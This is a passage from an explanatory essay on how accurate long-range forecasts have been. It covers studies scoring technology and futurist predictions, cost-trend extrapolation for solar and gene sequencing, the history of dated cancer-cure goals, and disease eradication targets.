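Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence in numbers, so nobody can measure their calibration. Most old collections, like Kahn and Wiener's, have no baseline to show how difficult the forecasts were. A baseline could be a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the existing trend.

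Most forecasters also had little reason to care about accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known old studies ever checked how their forecasts turned out. Newer projects have a milder version of this problem. In 2022 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked people to forecast 30 measures of human progress, including the cost of sequencing a genome, at horizons from one year to a hundred. It offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy on the one-year questions and $8,000 on the three-year questions. For longer horizons, it offered prizes only for written comments.

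### Studies that counted successes and failures

Several teams have scored old forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and subject, affected its accuracy. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the researchers had collected 2,279 forecasts and checked 1,055 of them.

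In one study, a forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. If someone in 1980 predicted an invention for 1990, the forecast succeeded if the invention appeared between 1987 and 1993. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did. This is a steep fall, especially since the margin widens with the horizon, so a 20-year forecast could be off by six years and still succeed.

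Fye and colleagues found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on a forecast's accuracy. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That conflicts with Muehlhauser's earlier impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists judge fairly well what will be feasible but often expect it too soon. He had not done a systematic survey, and he was thinking of bold technological visions, whereas Fye and colleagues drew on sources such as government documents.

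Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, which Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, completed in 2018. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in roughly a given year. This method suits forecasts of inventions better than forecasts of measurements. In 1972, a forecaster expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as worded. But the level reached 380 around 2005, which would count as a success with a 30% margin. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusions from the study, though he thought others might usefully score its forecasts in a different way.

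The most favourable results come from forecasts of military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable graders.

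*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) reports that forecasts of military technology were 76% true on average. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, scored 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) repeats the overall figure as "76% or better", depending on the definition of accuracy.

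Differences in scoring probably explain more of the gap between 14% and 76% than any special foresight among soldiers. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as achieved if anyone in any developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, by 2020. They did not mark a forecast down if the technology arrived early, whereas Fye and colleagues would have. They also gave partial credit and discarded vague statements. Large weapons programmes take about two decades, often after another ten years of basic science, so much of the equipment of 2020 was probably already in laboratories when the forecasters were writing. The study is therefore decent evidence that experts can foresee which existing research will lead to a working system, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee inventions nobody has started on.

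Smaller studies fall in between. Kott and Perconti describe one in which forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Tossing a coin for each would do that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though nobody knows how hard the questions were. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in a technology were no better at predicting it than non-experts. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

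Forecasts about computing and information technology were the most accurate in Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener, and again in the studies by Fye and colleagues and by Kott and Perconti, although the three used different scoring rules. Fye and colleagues could not explain this result from their data.

### Famous futurists, scored harshly and kindly

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people already famous for good or bad records. The scores were very low, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others had made too few checkable predictions to score.

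The research group Arb scored several hundred old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses, about 44% of Asimov's had come true, 47% of Clarke's and 35% of Heinlein's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, judged this record fine in a 2022 essay. He thought the past did not show long-range forecasting to be hopeless, particularly as these writers had put little visible effort into being accurate.

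Leniency towards ambiguous cases explains only a little of the gap. If all of them counted as failures, Clarke would still score about 40%, Asimov 35% and Heinlein 31%. More of the gap probably comes from differences in who was forecasting and what they claimed. Kurzweil and Kaku forecast rapid change in almost every field, often with dates, while anyone who makes hundreds of remarks about the future will include many modest ones. In Luu's own list, for example, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions, but his record would not help anyone looking for the next important invention.

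Measured accuracy also depends on how strictly predictions are graded, and Kurzweil's are the clearest example. An admirer credited him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that the admirer had cited and found 7% correct. Leniency over a year or two can't explain that gap, so the graders must have disagreed about what the predictions meant or what had happened.

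Luu found that the better forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because Luu picked most of the good forecasters from memory after the independent list had produced none. Wise, by contrast, found that expertise hardly helped.

### Tetlock's 25-year study

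Tetlock's long-running research, described in a 2005 book, provides a better test of expertise because he asked for numerical probabilities on carefully worded questions. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy declined towards chance but did not reach it, although people often cite the book for the claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. He also notes that by 2005 hardly any ten-year forecasts had come due, and no 25-year ones.

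Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). In both years, forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also assessed 40 possible border changes and secessions. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had about a minute per country.

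India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders changed. The researchers scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

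On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average error score of 0.034, against 0.057 for educated non-specialists. When specialists gave a country a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists, so their advantage did not come simply from raising more alarms. They were also more accurate than a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did slightly worse than non-specialists, at 0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within chance. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

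Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind nuclear weapons is much better understood than the causes of secession. A specialist could name the countries with a weapons programme and a threatening neighbour, and check whether allies or sanctions were likely to stop them. This fits the idea of judging predictability by whether anyone can name the remaining steps. But the technology was already over forty years old, so the forecasters had to predict who would choose to build it, not whether it could be built.

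The researchers acknowledge that they had few forecasters and chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They also note that the probability scale had no options between 0 and 10%, and that 65% of answers were zero. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, when individual errors were largest.

### How risk adds up

The study also tested whether people understand how probabilities build up over time. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

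1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

The expression (1 − *f*)^*T* is the chance that the event never happens in *T* periods. With a 1% chance each year, the chance over a century is 63%, not the 100% given by adding the yearly chances. A 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten years and 67% in twenty-five. The forecasters' answers were closer to this formula than to simple addition, but most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little.

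The formula can also help reveal hidden assumptions in a forecast. Suppose someone gives a new treatment an even chance of arriving within 25 years. At a constant rate, that implies about a 13% chance within the first five. If the forecaster puts the five-year chance at only 1%, they must expect the yearly chance to rise, and should be able to name the work that will raise it. Expecting a rise is often reasonable because research accumulates, but not if the forecaster chose the later date only because it seemed far enough away to be safe.

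### Extending a cost trend

Forecasts that extend a measured series avoid most of Muehlhauser's complaints, since the numbers are precise and anyone can test the method on past data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. At each point in a series, they estimated the trend using only the previous few years, then compared the forecast with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

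The forecasting model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's value plus a steady average change (the drift) and a random shock. Because the model uses logarithms, it describes percentage changes in cost. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the model predicts that the usual decline will resume from the higher price, with no extra fall to catch up.

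The variance of the forecast error, in logarithms, is then roughly:

*K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of the yearly shocks, *T* is the horizon in years, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *T* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The *T*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated trend, since even a small error is repeated every year. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the past record.

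For instance, take *K* = 0.15, 20 past changes and a horizon of 20 years:

1. *T* + *T*²/*m* is 20 + 400/20, which is 40.
2. Multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.9.
3. The square root, about 0.95, is one standard deviation.
4. Turning this back from a logarithm gives a factor of about 2.6.

The real cost has about a two-in-three chance of being between the forecast divided by 2.6 and the forecast multiplied by 2.6. In practice the errors were larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The correction that best fitted the data raises the factor from 2.6 to about 3.6. If a product's cost has been falling by 10% a year, the central forecast after 20 years is about a seventh of today's cost. The likely range is wide, from about a twenty-seventh to a half of today's cost, but still useful to someone planning a power grid.

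The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which to drop. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be a little slower than the trend implied.

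### Solar panels, wind and gene sequencing

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future solar prices. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and they expected the decline of about 10% a year to continue, with a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Their trend implies about 33 cents for 2023, in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the actual figure as about 26 cents. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast, and theirs was not the conventional view. Large models of energy and climate had long overestimated the future cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer judged that most of the more recent scenarios they examined were still too pessimistic about solar, partly because the scenarios started from outdated prices.

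Their paper also shows why it helps to forecast the parts of a technology's cost separately. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules and the cost of everything else in a solar plant, such as wiring and installation, have each fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen at all, probably because bigger turbines are harder to install. If those other costs stay fixed, the total must eventually level off even as turbines get cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35, while solar falls to about $8.

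The wind forecasts held up when tested against recent data that had been withheld. The 2050 figure for solar is less secure. If solar and wind kept growing at their present rate, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow. Under Wright's law, in which cost depends on the industry's total production to date, slower growth means that costs fall more slowly, and solar would cost $12 to $15 in 2050 instead. Past data hardly help to choose between Wright's law and a simple time trend, because production has usually risen over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two on many technologies, and Wright's law does only slightly better.

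Gene sequencing is much harder to forecast than solar power, although its cost has fallen much faster:

| | Solar modules | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in cost | About 10% | About 57% |
| Size of yearly shocks (*K*) | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Past yearly changes (*m*) | 33 | 12 |
| Central forecast, ten years on | 2.7 times cheaper | About 4,400 times cheaper |
| Typical error, simple formula | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 35 |
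| Typical error, corrected formula | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of more than 100 |

These forecasts and errors are calculated from Farmer and Lafond's estimates, although their correction is only approximate for a record as short as the one for sequencing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $5,000 in 2013 and $500 in 2022. Much of the early fall came in a few years after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. If the earlier trend had continued after 2013, a genome would have cost about $2.60 by 2022, so a forecast based on that trend would have been too low by a factor of almost 200. The typical error under the corrected formula is only slightly smaller than this, so even a forecast with a realistic margin of error can be too uncertain to be of much use.

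Trends can also accelerate unexpectedly. Kott measured the energy that weapons from the longbow to the tank can direct at a target, relative to their weight. This ratio doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. A forecaster in 1830 with five centuries of data would have expected it to slightly more than double by 1900, but the later rate implies about a 25-fold increase. Kott argues that disruptive inventions usually keep a trend steady, because each one takes over as the last runs out of room for improvement. This may well be true of computing, but a fitted curve doesn't guarantee that someone will invent the next replacement. Luu describes how Kurzweil extrapolated a curve to project ever-faster growth in computer chips, when engineers who knew how chips worked already expected performance gains to slow.

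### From a cheap tool to a cure

With a perfect forecast of sequencing costs, a hospital could predict when it will be able to afford to read every patient's genome, and a research institute could predict how many genomes it will be able to study. Neither could use it to predict when doctors will be able to treat the genetic faults they find. Biologists had identified the change that causes sickle cell disease by the end of the 1950s, when nobody could read a whole genome, but regulators did not approve Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for it, until 2023. Cheaper sequencing would have done little to shorten most of that wait, because doctors lacked a safe way to change the cells.

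A forecaster can't predict cures from the cost curve for genome sequencing alone. They would also need to know how many diseases have a cause that sequencing can reveal, how many of those causes a drug or an edited gene can correct, and how many of the resulting treatments will pass their trials. They could try to measure these separately, as Baumgärtner and Farmer did with the parts of a wind farm, and might find that the cheapest part stopped affecting the result long ago.

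## Curing cancer: the targets set since 1971

The campaign for a cure by 1976 began in December 1969, when the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". The philanthropist Mary Lasker paid for it, according to Cancer Health. The committee wanted to conquer the disease by the country's 200th birthday. It pointed out that drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 more. It also quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought a cure was close and the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon.

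The lobbyists were franker about the evidence in a campaign memo, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*. They admitted that the four or five treatable cancers were minor, and that drugs brought only temporary remission in the cancers that killed the most people. They also noted in brackets that cancer is "really a group of diseases". But they argued that the United States had succeeded with atomic energy and the Moon landing once it had set a national goal and paid for it. The comparison was poor because engineers already knew the laws that govern rockets when the Apollo programme began, and could list most of what they had to build. In 1969 biologists did not know in any detail what turns a normal cell cancerous, so nobody could list the steps to a cure.

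President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, calling it a "national commitment for the conquest of cancer", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The Future's War on Cancer* (2011) recounts. The Act expanded federal research funding, but its stated goal had no deadline. In a 1975 report reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, National Cancer Institute (NCI) director Frank Rauscher described that goal as finding and applying ways to reduce cases, illness and deaths. The 1976 target date therefore came from the lobbyists, and the cancer death rate was still rising when that year arrived.

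### Half the deaths by 2000

In 1984 the NCI, the federal agency in charge of the programme, set its own target of halving the cancer death rate by 2000, as The Cancer Letter reported in *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*. The NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, explained the plan in 1986 in a publication of the ACCC, an association of American cancer centres. The reduction was to be measured from the 1980 death rate, with half of it coming from prevention and screening and half from treatment.

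This target was much better reasoned than the 1976 one because it did not depend on a discovery. The institute assumed only that people would make full use of existing knowledge. Even so, the rate in 2000 was only about 4% below its 1980 level. The institute's detailed objectives, excerpted in The Cancer Letter, set a slightly easier target of half the rate *projected* for 2000, but the country missed that by almost as much.

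One problem was that making full use of existing knowledge required millions of people to change their habits. Peter Greenwald, who ran the institute's prevention division, later complained in The Cancer Letter that people had concentrated on the projected death rates and neglected the effort needed to change behaviour. Some of the knowledge was also uncertain. The institute believed that about 35% of cancer deaths were related to diet, and wanted Americans to eat less fat. In 2006 the Women's Health Initiative reported that, in a trial of nearly 49,000 older women, a low-fat diet had not significantly reduced breast or bowel cancer over about eight years. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was sound, but lung cancer takes decades to develop, so many of the benefits of quitting in the 1980s came after the deadline.

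### No deaths by 2015

In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, a later NCI director, told the institute's advisers that his goal was "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). He did not promise to eliminate cancer itself. He wrote on the NCI website that doctors had spent the twentieth century trying to "seek and destroy" tumours, and that a better understanding of genes and molecules would now let them "target and control" the disease.

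Von Eschenbach claimed that this goal was feasible, so it can be treated as a forecast, even though leaders sometimes set impossible goals to motivate people. He said it was "not a pipe dream" in an interview for The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), and defended it again when his advisers questioned him that June.

The timetable alone should have ruled out the goal of ending cancer deaths by 2015. A new cancer drug usually takes about a decade to get from its first human trial to approval, so treatments for nearly every lethal cancer would have had to be in trials already when the goal was set in 2003. They were not, and nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. The death rate had fallen by about 17% since 2003, which was real progress but far short of the goal.

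### The difference between a cure and a falling death rate

A cure means a patient's cancer is gone for good. The death rate from cancer can also fall because fewer people get it, doctors find it early enough to remove it, or patients live with it until they die of something else.

Statisticians adjust the death rate for age by calculating what it would be if the population always had the same mix of ages. Otherwise an ageing population would hide any progress. In 2023, for example, 4,981 more Americans died of cancer than in 2022, but the age-adjusted rate fell by 1.5%.

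The newest figures, which run through 2023, come from the American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). The cancer death rate rose by about 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991, fell by 1.0% a year until 2001, and has fallen by 1.5% a year since then. In 2023 it was 141.4 deaths per 100,000 people, 34% below the 1991 peak and just under 30% below the 1975 rate.

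Survival statistics look better still. Five-year relative survival, which compares patients with similar people in the general population, rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. But this figure can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a tumour will kill a man at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he dies within five years, but if they find it when he is 63, he counts as a five-year survivor. Diagnosing more slow-growing tumours can also raise the figure. Survival for pancreatic cancer has risen from 4% to 13% since the mid-1990s, partly because scans now find more of a slow-growing type. For the common type, it is only 8%.

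Even long survival may not be a cure. Chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, used to kill most patients within five years. Drugs that block the abnormal enzyme behind it now give most patients a near-normal life expectancy, but many have to keep taking the drugs. Siegel said in a news release that research had turned many cancers "from a death sentence into a chronic disease" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Von Eschenbach had hoped for something close to this, but for far more patients.

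### Smoking, screening and treatment

Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) used statistical models to estimate how many deaths Americans had avoided from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. The total was 5.94 million, according to the National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024):

| Cancer | Deaths averted | Main reasons |
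|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking 98%, treatment 2% |
| Breast | 1 million | Treatment 75%, screening 25% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | Screening 79%, treatment 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | Screening 56%, treatment 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | Screening 100% |

By these figures, reduced smoking accounts for about 57% of the averted deaths across the five cancers, screening for 23% and treatment for 20%. The shares would differ for cancer as a whole, because these five cause less than half of all cancer deaths. The researchers chose them partly because ways to prevent, detect or treat them exist, and left out the leukaemias, where treatment accounts for most of the averted deaths. They also note that lung cancer treatment was largely palliative before 2014, so treatment's share has probably grown since.

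### Bailar and Gornik's criticism

The cancer death rate had only just begun to fall when Bailar and Gornik (1997) judged the war on cancer a failure in *Cancer Undefeated*. They found that the age-adjusted rate was 6.0% higher in 1994 than in 1970. They called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing" and wanted to move money from treatment research to prevention. They made an exception for children and young adults, whose prospects had improved greatly, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993.

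The 6.0% rise depends on how one adjusts for age. Bailar and Gornik used the age mix of 1990. With the much younger population of 1940 as the standard, the rise over the same years is only 1.2%, based on the figures in CancerNetwork's *Overall US Cancer Mortality Rate Falls for the First Time*. The rate was falling among younger people and rising among older ones, so a standard with more old people made the trend look worse. The 1990 standard was a reasonable choice, since most people who die of cancer are old. But even a target as precise as "halve the age-adjusted death rate" is incomplete until someone specifies the standard population.

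The later decline does not refute the paper, because Bailar and Gornik expected it. They wrote that even if the rate rose again, it would "surely" resume falling within a few years because people had cut down on smoking. This was an excellent forecast, and an unusually safe one, since the drop in smoking had already happened and its effect on the rate was delayed.

Bailar and Gornik were less accurate about treatment. They warned against assuming that "marvelous new treatments" were waiting to be discovered, since researchers had made similar claims for decades. Four years later, American regulators approved the first of the drugs that transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Since the mid-1990s, five-year survival has risen from 32% to 62% for myeloma, another blood cancer, and from 16% to 35% for melanoma that has spread through the body. Bailar and Gornik could not have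 foreseen which cancers would become more treatable. Their scepticism about treatment's overall effect was still sound, since prevention and screening accounted for most of the deaths averted in the five common cancers.

### Why there is no single date for a cure

Cancers start in different tissues, through different genetic faults, and a drug that works on one often does nothing to another. A forecaster would therefore need to estimate a separate cure date for each. Cancer as a whole would be cured only on the last of those dates, so curing the first four gave very little evidence of when the last would follow.

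Cancer cells also pick up new mutations as they divide, and some of these happen to protect them from a drug. Suppose, as an invented example, that one cell in ten million resists a drug. A tumour a centimetre across may have a billion cells, so about a hundred would survive treatment. The tumour would shrink until it was hard to find, and then the survivors would grow back. Remission was therefore weaker evidence of progress towards a cure than the 1969 campaigners took it to be.

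A second drug can help a great deal. If one cell in ten million also resists that drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one cell in a hundred trillion resists both, and the tumour probably has none. But the two kinds are often not independent. Some cells make a molecular pump that expels many different drugs, so a single change can make a cell resistant to several at once.

### Cancers that doctors can often cure or prevent

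Childhood leukaemia was an early success for drug combinations. In the late 1940s Farber achieved remissions with single drugs, but the children relapsed. Doctors began combining drugs in the 1960s and spent decades refining the doses and schedules. Siegel and colleagues report that five-year survival among children with leukaemia has risen from 50% in the mid-1970s to 89% now. The treatment can do lasting harm. In one study of people who had survived childhood cancer of any kind, nearly one in six had a serious heart or circulatory problem by the age of 50, compared with fewer than 1% of others.

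Testicular cancer also became highly curable. Five-year survival rose from 83% in the mid-1970s to 96% in the mid-1990s, largely because doctors found in the 1970s that drug combinations including cisplatin could cure even tumours that had spread.

In 1969, a forecaster could have made a good case that childhood leukaemia would become mostly curable, because some children were already surviving for years and doctors had many combinations still to try. The campaigners went wrong by extending that forecast to about 200 diseases.

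Nearly all cases of cervical cancer have the same cause, persistent infection with human papillomavirus. A vaccine against the virus has been available in the United States since 2006, and Siegel and colleagues write that it can "virtually eliminate" the disease. A large fall in cases over the coming decades is therefore easy to predict wherever most children get the vaccine. In 2023, coverage among American teenagers ranged from 38% in Mississippi to 84% in Rhode Island. Even a large fall in cases will have little effect on total US cancer deaths, since cervical cancer causes fewer than 1% of them.

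### The arithmetic of the 2022 goal

In February 2022 President Joe Biden set a goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. The Cancer Letter's *Biden reignites Cancer Moonshot, convenes "Cancer Cabinet" to increase screening* (2022) reports that he called this "completely doable". He reasoned partly from the trend, saying that the rate had hardly changed in the first 25 years after the National Cancer Act and had fallen by more than 25% in the next 25 years, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Biden to reignite Cancer Moonshot program to reduce cancer deaths by 50%* (2022).

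If the rate falls by a fraction *r* every year, it halves in 25 years when:

(1 − *r*)^25 = 0.5

This gives *r* = 0.027, or about 2.7% a year, well above the current pace:

| Yearly fall | Where that pace has occurred | Total fall by 2047 | Year the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | All cancers, 1991–2001 | 22% | 2091 |
| 1.5% | All cancers, 2001–2023 | 31% | 2068 |
| 2.7% | Needed for the goal | 50% | 2047 |
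| 4.1% | Lung cancer, 2013–2023 | 65% | 2039 |

The goal looks harder when lung cancer is separated from other cancers. Lung cancer causes a little over a fifth of cancer deaths, but its rapid decline accounts for about 60% of the overall fall in the cancer death rate. The death rate from all other cancers combined has been falling by only about 0.8% a year. If both trends continued, the overall rate would fall by about 28% by 2047, slightly less than the simple extrapolation implies, because lung cancer would make up a shrinking share of deaths.

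New treatments, including any that AI helps to discover, could speed this up, but the history of melanoma suggests that one breakthrough is not enough. After two decades with little change, its death rate fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, as new drugs for advanced disease came into use. Since then it has fallen by only 1.2% a year. To keep the overall rate falling by 2.7% a year, researchers would need a series of such advances, including some against the most common cancers.

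Wider use of existing methods is a surer way to reduce cancer deaths. In *Shooting for the Moon*, Canadian researchers estimated that prevention and screening could avert at most about a third of the cancer deaths otherwise projected for 2050. That would be two-thirds of the reduction needed to halve them, but it would require far wider uptake than today. Only 18% of Americans eligible for lung cancer screening had a scan in the year before a 2022 survey. The NCI's target for 2000 also depended on much wider uptake of existing methods.

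A fall of around 30% by 2047 is therefore a reasonable prediction, and a fall of 50% is possible but unlikely unless the decline speeds up markedly. If the rate has kept falling by 1.5% a year since 2023, it will have to fall by about 3% a year from now on to be 50% lower by 2047.

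## Ending infectious diseases: smallpox, polio, malaria and HIV

A campaign against an infectious disease can have a much clearer finish than one against cancer. Eradication means the permanent end of a disease's natural transmission worldwide, and one new case is enough to show that it has not happened. Governments have set several dated targets for it through the World Health Organization (WHO):

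| Disease | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Set in 1955: worldwide eradication, country by country | Dropped as a global goal in 1969; about 282 million cases in 2024 |
| Smallpox | Set in 1966: within ten years, starting in 1967 | Last natural case in October 1977 |
| Polio | Set in 1988: by 2000 | At least 53 cases of wild polio in 2026, by 1 December |
| Guinea worm | Set in 1991: by the end of 1995 | 10 human cases in 2025 |

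### Why the smallpox target was realistic

When WHO began its intensified programme in 1967, smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people a year. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and the malaria campaign was in trouble. In 1965 the microbiologist René Dubos predicted that eradication programmes would become "a curiosity item on library shelves". Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran the programme, later recalled that WHO's director-general had expected it to fail. The programme succeeded, about ten months after its deadline. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia.

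Smallpox itself gave better grounds for optimism about eradication than the record of other campaigns did. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and patients rarely infected anyone before the rash appeared. Searchers could therefore show villagers a picture of the rash and ask whether they had seen anyone with it. The virus had no animal host, so it could not return from the wild once people stopped passing it on. One dose of vaccine protected for years, and the freeze-dried form survived tropical heat. Vaccination had already eliminated the disease from Europe and North America.

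WHO's original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of people in every affected country. If each patient would infect *R* other people in a population without immunity, cases start to fall once the immune share exceeds:

1 − 1/*R*

For smallpox *R* was around 5, which means that 80% of people had to be immune to stop it spreading. But this assumes that people mix evenly, and in crowded parts of India outbreaks continued even where vaccination coverage was higher than that.

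In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, so his team located the current cases by radio, vaccinated the people around them, and then vaccinated in the places where those people were likely to travel. Transmission in the region stopped within months, although fewer than half the inhabitants had been vaccinated. This method, ring vaccination, worked because smallpox spread fairly slowly and the vaccine still protected people who received it within a few days of exposure.

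Governments set the ten-year goal before Foege tried this, so they could not have based it on his results. They had a sound vaccine and a good target, and someone found the missing method in time.

The features that make a disease easier to eradicate are easy to identify in hindsight. Rinderpest, a lethal cattle disease, is a useful check because it was eradicated after smallpox. It also caused obvious illness, a single vaccine gave lasting protection, and the virus did not persist in wild animals once cattle were immune. In 1994 the UN's food agency set a target of eradicating rinderpest by 2010. The last known outbreak was in 2001, and the agency declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

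### What malaria, polio and Guinea worm lack

| | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio | Guinea worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are infections easy to see? | Yes | No, many carriers feel well | No, about 1 in 200 causes paralysis | Yes in people, but often missed in animals |
| Can it persist outside people? | No | The main parasites need mosquitoes, but no other animal | No | Yes, in dogs and other animals |
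| Is there a lasting vaccine? | Yes, one dose | Only partial protection | Yes, but it takes several doses | No vaccine |
| Does tracing cases work? | Yes | Only where cases are already rare | Poorly, because most infections are silent | Yes, when people report worms quickly |

The malaria campaign relied on spraying house walls with the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes rest on walls after biting, and it could kill them before the parasites inside them had matured enough to infect anyone else. WHO expected each country to need about four years of spraying and three of surveillance. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded just 17 cases in 1963 and cut back its spraying, but by 1969 it had more than half a million cases a year. Mosquitoes were also becoming resistant to DDT.

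The campaign helped end malaria in southern Europe and several other places, but it left out most of tropical Africa, where the problem was far harder. In 2007 the epidemiologist David Smith and colleagues estimated *R* for 121 African populations and found a median of 115, with some values above 3,000. If *R* is 115, a control programme must block more than 99% of transmission to eliminate malaria. In 2021 WHO recommended a malaria vaccine for wide use for the first time. In its main trial, the vaccine reduced cases in young children by about a third over four years.

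In 1988, polio looked more like smallpox, since it has no animal host and good vaccines exist. There were then an estimated 350,000 cases a year, and two of the three wild types of the virus have since disappeared. The main difficulty is that only 1 in 200 infections causes paralysis, so the virus has about a 37% chance of infecting 200 people without paralysing anyone. By the time doctors notice a case, vaccinating only the people around it probably won't stop the virus. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also spread among unvaccinated children and occasionally regain the ability to paralyse.

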